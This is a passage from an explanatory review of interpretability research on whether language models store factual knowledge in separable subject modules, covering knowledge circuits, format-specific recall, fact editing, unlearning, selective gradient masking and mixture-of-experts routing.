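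A property such as "country of X" is also hard to distinguish from an answer type. An entity with links to two countries would help. Easter Island belongs to Chile, but the explorer Jacob Roggeveen, who reached it in 1722, came from the Netherlands. A mapping that only extracts the country most closely associated with an entity would give the same answer whether the question was which country the island belongs to or which country this explorer came from.

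### Circuits for kinds of knowledge

Earlier work often looked for one circuit per relation. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, built a circuit in GPT-2 Medium for each of 14 kinds of knowledge, including capitals, official languages and the colour inside a fruit. They found each circuit with ACDC, the search algorithm used in the study of rare and common words, and tested connections by setting them to zero.

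With fewer than 10% of the connections left, the circuits ranked the right answer in their top ten predictions for 73% of the facts used to build them. The share ranged from 100% for capitals to 20% for fruit colours. On new facts about official languages, the circuit ranked the right answer in the top ten 75% of the time, compared with 16% for the whole model. Yao and colleagues suggest that other parts of the model may add noise. Alternatively, the circuit may raise the scores of common languages in general, which would often be enough to put the right one in the top ten.

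For "The official language of France is", the researchers found that one head in layer 14 attends to the words for the relation and promotes words such as "language". Another head in the same layer brings information from "France" to the last token, and by the end of the MLP block in layer 17, "French" is the most likely answer. The first head could plausibly help answer a question about a person's native language too. Finding 14 circuits does not rule this out, because the researchers searched separately for each kind of knowledge and would have obtained 14 circuits even if the model used the same parts every time.

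Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, classified components by how widely the model uses them. They traced which components contributed to each token in sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa", for 160 facts and ten relations. They did this at 40 points early in the training of OLMo-7B and again in the finished model. A component was

- general if it contributed across the whole sentence for facts of all kinds
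- tied to entities if it contributed mainly to the tokens of the entity and the answer
- tied to a relation if it contributed to the answers for that relation but had neither of the broader roles
- tied to a fact if it contributed to the answer for that fact and had no broader role.

In the finished model, 233 of the 1,024 attention heads were general, 78 were tied to relations and 99 to single facts. Only about 13 were tied to entities, and the remaining 601 had no role in these facts. At the first point examined, only 8 heads were tied to relations and 11 to facts, so most of the specialisation developed during training. Most of the MLP blocks counted as general, although Hakimi and colleagues note that a unit with so many neurons will tend to look general even if its neurons are specialised.

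The heads tied to single facts were very unstable. Those at the last of the 40 checkpoints had an overlap of only 0.2 with those in the finished model. Hakimi and colleagues describe that checkpoint as the one just before the final model, but the model was trained on more than twice as much text after it as before it, so heads had plenty of time to change roles.

The classification has no category for a head that serves several relations within one subject. A head that helps with every fact about countries would be classified as tied to relations, or as general if it contributed widely enough. The answers are also mostly places and people's names. The results therefore indicate that a model has both widely used and specialised heads, but they don't show whether the specialised heads specialise by subject.

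### One fact in several formats

A model can also process the same fact differently depending on how someone asks for it. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this by asking for each fact, such as the capital of France, in several formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice and true-or-false statements.

They first followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. If all formats used the same stored fact, the model should be able to give a fact in a second format once it knew the fact in one format and could handle the second. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, the model did not do so by the expected point. The result was similar with looser and stricter criteria for knowing a fact.

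They also tested a simple model in which a fact has a fixed difficulty and a format has a fixed difficulty:

$$\log P(\text{correct} \mid f, t) = a_f + b_t$$

Here $a_f$ depends only on the fact and $b_t$ only on the format. This formula did not fit the data at any checkpoint. In the fully trained language model, 23% of the variation came from particular combinations of fact and format, so some facts were unusually easy or hard in some formats.

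In a second experiment, Elhelo and colleagues searched three other models for small sets of heads and neurons that matter for one fact in one format. Ablating a set had to remove the answer, and copying its activations into a prompt with the entity's name blanked out had to restore it. Neither intervention should affect other facts or the same fact in other formats. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, ablating these sets lowered accuracy on their targets by 29% to 89% of its original level, and by at most 8% elsewhere. Copying their activations recovered 69% to about 100% of the accuracy lost by blanking out the name.

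These sets are not direct evidence that the model keeps formats apart in normal use. The search rewarded sets that spared other formats, and it did not allow two formats of the same fact to share any parts. If a model has many redundant routes to a fact, as Hochman and colleagues found, such a search might find separate sets for almost any division. Treating two groups of wordings for the same open question as different formats would test this. If the search separated them equally well, the separation would not be specific to formats. The sets did work on wordings that the search had not used, which is some evidence that the division is not arbitrary, and the training results do not depend on the search.

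The separation also varied with question format. Elhelo and colleagues scored how hard each set was to ablate without causing other damage, with 0 meaning perfect separation. Multiple-choice and true-or-false formats averaged 0.21, while formats in which the model produces the answer itself averaged 0.11. These results, along with the effect of format that Zhou and colleagues found in neurons, suggest format as another possible line of division besides subject and relation.

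### A comparison that could separate the explanations

None of these studies fully crosses subjects with relations. A simple design would use the same two relations in chemistry and geography.

| | Discoverer | Year of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Phosphorus was discovered by (Hennig Brand) | Phosphorus was discovered in (1669) |
| Geography | Easter Island was discovered by (Jacob Roggeveen) | Easter Island was discovered in (1722) |

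("Discovered" has a looser meaning for the island, which already had inhabitants when Roggeveen arrived.) With many elements and islands, researchers could find the important features for each of the four cells and measure the overlap between every pair. Two cells can share a subject, a relation or neither. In the simplest case, each shared property adds a fixed amount to the overlap:

$$J \approx \beta_0 + \beta_S\,[\text{same subject}] + \beta_R\,[\text{same relation}]$$

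where each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the average overlap is 0.10 for cells that share neither, 0.15 for cells that share a subject and 0.35 for cells that share a relation. Then $\beta_S$ is 0.05 and $\beta_R$ is 0.25, so the relation matters five times as much as the subject. Two random halves of the same cell share both and should overlap by about 0.40. If they actually overlap by 0.60, some features probably belong to a particular combination, such as discoverers of elements. This is the same kind of test that Elhelo and colleagues applied to facts and formats.

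Ablation would show whether the overlap has any consequences. The researchers would ablate the features found for discoverers of elements, test all four cells with new entities, and subtract the damage caused by ablating random features. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of damage across the cells.

| What the features follow | Discoverers of elements | Years for elements | Discoverers of islands | Years for islands |
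|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Large damage | Large damage | Little | Little |
| Relation | Large damage | Little | Large damage | Little |
| The combination of both | Large damage | Little | Little | Little |
| Neither (one shared mechanism) | Large damage | Large damage | Large damage | Large damage |

The four cells alone would not show whether a "chemistry" feature responds to chemistry in general or only to elements, because all the chemistry prompts are about elements. Adding prompts about inventions such as nylon, and about lakes as well as islands, would help, because a real chemistry feature should matter for nylon but not for Lake Victoria. Relation and answer type also vary together, because the answers are people when the prompt asks for a discoverer and years otherwise. The researchers could separate them with two relations that have the same type of answer, such as the country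 an island belongs to and the country its discoverer came from.

Wording needs similar care, because the phrase "was discovered by" appears in both subjects. The researchers could find the features with one wording and test them with another, such as "The first person to find phosphorus was". They would also need to use one format throughout, or run the whole design in each of two formats, and choose facts so that the model's accuracy is about equal in each cell.

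The same design could help explain the modest specificity that Armstrong and colleagues found for broad subjects. They kept the multiple-choice format constant, but quantitative questions probably involve different relations and more calculation than questions about history or biology. If the specificity disappeared when the relations were matched across subjects, it should not be attributed to subject matter.

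## What the results mean for modular views of knowledge

If a model's knowledge is modular, a developer should be able to remove or correct its knowledge of chemistry without changing its knowledge of history. But "modular" can refer to at least four properties, and a model's knowledge of a subject can have some of them without the others.

| Property | What it would mean for chemistry | Test |
|---|---|---|
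| Decodable | The activations reveal that a question is about chemistry | Train a classifier on the activations |
| Selective | Some parts are active mainly on chemistry questions | Compare activity across subjects |
| Removable | Ablating certain parts harms chemistry and little else | Measure a damage matrix |
| Co-located | Chemistry's parts lie close together, for instance in one layer | Record where they are |

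### Why a decodable subject may not be removable

Suppose a model answers correctly only if the activations of two neurons add up to at least 4. The activations are 3 and 2 on chemistry questions, and 2 and 3 on geography questions. A classifier that checks which neuron is more active always identifies the subject. But ablating the first neuron leaves a total of 2 for chemistry and 3 for geography, so the model fails at both, and the same happens if the second is ablated instead. The subject can therefore be decoded perfectly even though ablating either neuron doesn't remove one subject alone. Armstrong and colleagues found a milder version of this gap between decoding and selective removal in real models.

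A model may also represent something that it doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined three variables in small transformers that process nested brackets. All three were decodable, but the models did not rely on all of them.

Even a successful attack on a classifier proves little. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) estimated which directions in a model's activations carry the language of the text, then subtracted them:

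$$h' = h - \lambda\, U U^\top h$$

The columns of $U$ are the estimated directions, and $\lambda = 1$ removes them completely. The accuracy of a classifier trained before the subtraction dropped to about chance level, but a new one trained on the edited activations was still almost perfect, so the information remained in other directions.

Removing the parts of a model that respond selectively to one subject may not damage its performance on that subject in particular. Armstrong and colleagues report that Le and Li ablated neurons that an earlier method had chosen because they were active in one language, and found almost no damage specific to that language. Whether damage appears specific also depends on what else the researcher tests. Code neurons seemed to matter only for code until Armstrong and colleagues tried mathematics problems.

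Removable parts also don't have to be next to each other. The code neurons are spread fairly evenly across the layers. Within each layer, the neurons for all the languages and code are so mixed that Armstrong and colleagues found no block of 128 consecutive neurons free of them. That matters for compressing a model block by block, but it is little help in understanding how the model works, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their weights leaves the output unchanged.

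### What targeted change requires

The best case for the modular view is compatible with shared circuits. If a model applies the same steps to different stored content, changing the weights that hold facts about gold would not affect facts about rivers, however much the two circuits overlap. On this view, the low specificity of whole heads and MLP blocks would not prevent such edits, because a developer would leave the shared parts unchanged.

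The opposing case is that most of the weights used to recall a chemistry fact also have other uses. The neurons that contribute most to an answer tend to contribute to many others, and if only the neurons specific to that fact are removed, the model may still be able to recall it in another way. Subjects also overlap in content, so a model trained without biology would presumably be worse at medicine, even if models stored the two subjects entirely separately. A fair test of removing a subject therefore compares the edited model with one trained without that subject.

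### Editing one fact at a time

Model editing changes a single fact without retraining the model. The best-known method is ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing. It makes a rank-one change to a weight matrix $W$ in one MLP block, which means adding the product of two vectors:

$$(W + u v^\top)\,k = W k + u\,(v \cdot k)$$

Here $k$ is the block's internal vector for an entity. If $v \cdot k$ is large for the Space Needle and close to zero for every other entity, the edit changes the city the model gives for the Space Needle but not the locations it gives for other landmarks.

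Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit from their tracing results, on the reasonable assumption that one should edit a fact where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact, edited it at several layers, and measured how far each edit moved the probability $p$ of the new answer towards 1:

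$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Tracing did not predict where edits would work. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual layer to edit in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

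Those percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

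They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. This explanation fits the alternative routes that Hochman and colleagues later found. It also means that a successful edit is not evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer, and that a developer can change a specific fact even if no separate module stores it.

Researchers still locate facts to decide where to edit. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), for example, selects individual neurons and freezes the later layers to protect the model's general language ability. But training may move the circuit it is supposed to change, according to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026). Studies of editing and unlearning report a large advantage from updating the parts of a known circuit rather than random parts, but the paper's general tests did not find an advantage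 that large. Its explanation is that factual knowledge depends mainly on MLP blocks, whose circuits barely move during an update, while skills that depend on attention have circuits that do move. If so, locating knowledge may help researchers choose which weights to edit, even though causal tracing doesn't help them choose a layer.

*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) calls editing strong evidence that local changes can alter some kinds of knowledge, but notes that nearly all of this work concerns single facts. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating particular attention heads can remove whole capabilities. Neither result establishes whether models divide knowledge by subject. For example, an edit might change a model's answer for the symbol for gold even if no part of the model serves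 chemistry as a whole.

### Removing biology

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on a whole subject in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology to parts they could delete afterwards. Their method builds on *Gradient Routing* (2024), which controls where a network learns something by blocking some of the updates from each piece of training data.

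Shilov and colleagues used a method they call selective gradient masking. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. Articles labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the text, could update only the reserved parts. For a tenth of the other text, the researchers switched the reserved parts off so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining text could update everything. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero.

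They compared it with two models that never saw the articles in question. The weak filter dropped only biology articles, and the strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. To make the losses comparable, they fitted a curve $\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}$ that relates an ordinary model's prediction error $\ell$ to its training compute $C$. The penalty is then the share of compute that the intervention has in effect wasted:

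$$\text{penalty} = 1 - \left(\frac{\ell_{\text{ordinary}}}{\ell}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ were 0.1, for example, an error only 5% higher would mean a penalty of 39%.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

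Removing biology hardly affected geography and history, but it considerably damaged the group that includes chemistry. Part of that damage must come from the missing text, because the neighbouring subjects lost 7% even under the weak filter, where the model had no biology parts to delete. The rest of the 38% loss comes from the masking method. Some of it is a general loss, since masking also did worse than the weak filter on distant subjects. Some may come from deleting biology that the model learned from medical articles and stored in the reserved parts. Some of the filters' figures are negative because the researchers replaced the missing articles with more of the remaining ones.

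Only part of the 99% penalty on biology came from the deletion, because the penalty was already 85% with the reserved parts still in place. One head and 64 neurons per layer, trained almost alone, had not learned the subject well. Shilov and colleagues then reserved 256 neurons and let biology articles update some of the shared weights. The penalty on biology was 30% before deletion and 88% after. This is a better demonstration of a removable module, but the model retains more biology knowledge after deletion than in the first setup.

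To measure leakage with perfect labels, they removed Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They hid the labels of 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model knew roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Larger models leaked less, though the largest had only 64 million parameters. Even in ordinary models, languages separate much more easily than subjects, so biology could well leak more.

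Leakage was low because unlabelled Spanish text still mostly updated the reserved parts. Once labelled examples have made those parts good at Spanish, the parts respond most strongly to any further Spanish and receive most of the correction. The researchers call this absorption.

### Removal after ordinary training

Developers more often want to remove knowledge from a model that already exists. Shilov and colleagues applied one such method, RMU, to an ordinary model and then retrained it on biology. The model regained its original performance within 50 training steps. The same recovery took 350 steps with selective gradient masking or the strict filter, and 325 with the weak filter. RMU apparently suppressed the knowledge without removing most of it.

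Removing knowledge from an ordinary model can also damage related knowledge. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, used two common unlearning methods to remove single Wikipedia articles. The models lost facts from similar articles about as fast as facts that appeared only in the target article. A model retrained without the article kept the related facts, so the methods caused this damage, not any dependence between the facts. This supports the opposing case, although an article is much smaller than a subject.

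Leaving text out of the training data from the start works better, but it requires training a new model. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, while the model kept its useful capabilities. Filtering can evidently remove part of a subject and leave the rest.

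### Switchable modules

One model can also hold several removable modules. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added four small modules to every MLP block, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is a large core that is always on, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 or 0. When the model reads virology text, the core and the virology module work together. The correction always updates the module, but it updates the core only half the time. Blocking it more often would separate virology better, but the model would also learn less virology.

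In a model with 800 million parameters, switching the modules off had about the same effect as never training on those subjects. General performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model, and the modules added at most 10% to the active parameters in the MLP blocks. Any combination of modules could be on at once. When half the data had no labels, the model performed on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. Most of that 60% is probably general language ability, which helps to predict any text.

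The pattern held for models of up to 5 billion parameters, with only one training run at each of the two largest sizes. On removed subjects, the gap between the modular and ordinary models widened with size, but Roland and colleagues point out that larger models were still better at those subjects than smaller ones. They measured only how well the models predict text. They also averaged over the removed subjects, so the results don't show whether removing virology harms the rest of biology more than it harms physics. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, warns that some capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

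Ghosal and colleagues took separation much further by giving each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles its own removable set of neurons. Each layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, and each article activates a random but fixed set of 100 from the pool. A fact found in only one article is stored mainly in that article's set. Updates from all the other articles interfere with learning the fact in the shared neurons, but far fewer of those updates affect the article's own set. The set therefore learns the fact first, leaving little error for the shared neurons to correct.

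To remove an article, the researchers instead activated the set for the most similar other article. The model lost most of the facts found only in the removed article and kept those that also appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without the article.

This is a counterexample to the idea that parts with many uses prevent clean removal. Each neuron in the pool is active for about 75,000 articles, but two articles share on average only 1.25 of their 100 neurons, so each article has its own combination. Even this small overlap limits the method, because permanently deleting the neuron sets of 100 articles would switch off about 72% of the pool and damage nearly everything else. To remove a whole subject, one would have to give it a single set from the start, as Ghosal and colleagues did for the Harry Potter books.

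### Whether experts specialise in subjects

Mixture-of-experts models have a router that sends each token to a few experts, but despite their name, these experts do not seem to be subject modules. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that the developers of Mixtral, one such model, compared routing across the parts of a large text collection and found that it followed syntax more closely than topic. Some experts do favour one part of the collection. But if experts were dedicated to domains, most would receive almost none of a domain's tokens and a few would receive very many, and *RouterInterp* argues that routing across whole layers does not show this pattern. It proposes that each expert covers a scattered set of very small domains.

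*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) comes closest to testing school subjects, because it groups the subjects of a standard exam benchmark into nine domains. It found a "standing committee" of experts that the router selects most often across nearly all of them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes most experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as completing word endings, but it also found some in the middle and later layers that resemble domain experts. One responds to legal and patent citations, though it could be responding to their format as much as to their legal content.

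Zhou and colleagues studied neurons within experts that mattered for only one of their five domains. They measured an expert's enrichment for a domain by dividing the domain's share of these neurons in the expert by its share in the whole layer. If medicine accounts for 20% of such neurons in the layer but 40% in one expert, that expert's enrichment for medicine is 2. Every domain had enriched experts in every layer they examined. But an expert enriched for medicine can still contain neurons for code, and deleting the expert would remove both.

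Training can make experts follow domains more closely. *Dynamic Expert Specialization* (2025) records which experts each domain uses most, then lets the domain's text update only those, while keeping a pool of shared experts. The shared pool seems important. Roland and colleagues tested DEMix, an older design that gives each domain its own expert and has no shared experts. It did badly when some domains had little text, because every expert had to learn basic language for itself.

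### What success in training implies

Selective gradient masking shows that a model can keep biology largely apart from geography. It doesn't show that models normally do so, because the researchers decided in advance where biology should be stored and blocked the updates that would have stored it elsewhere. In ordinary training, every article can update every weight, and nothing favours storing biology in one particular attention head and 64 neurons.

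The results weaken one explanation for the lack of subject neurons in ordinary models. Armstrong and colleagues argue that subjects share neurons because their texts share so much vocabulary and grammar. Biology and medicine texts share plenty of both, yet masking still partly separated the two subjects. Similar text therefore does not make separation impossible, though it may explain why ordinary training does not push a model to separate subjects.

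Even without labels, ordinary training could produce some specialisation through absorption, if a part of the model that happens to be slightly better at biology goes on to learn more of it. The modest specificity of subject neurons could result from absorption or from differences in relations and question types. Encouraging neurons to form separate groups does not seem to be enough to make them specialise. Roland and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewarding a network for forming groups that interact little produced smaller circuits but no more specialisation by task.

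A more direct comparison would start with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same articles. Researchers would find the head and 64 neurons in each layer that matter most for biology, delete them, and measure the loss on biology, chemistry and history separately. If the loss rose far more on biology than on history, ordinary training would have produced part of the separation by itself. If it rose about equally on all three, the mask would have caused almost all of the separation in the masked model.
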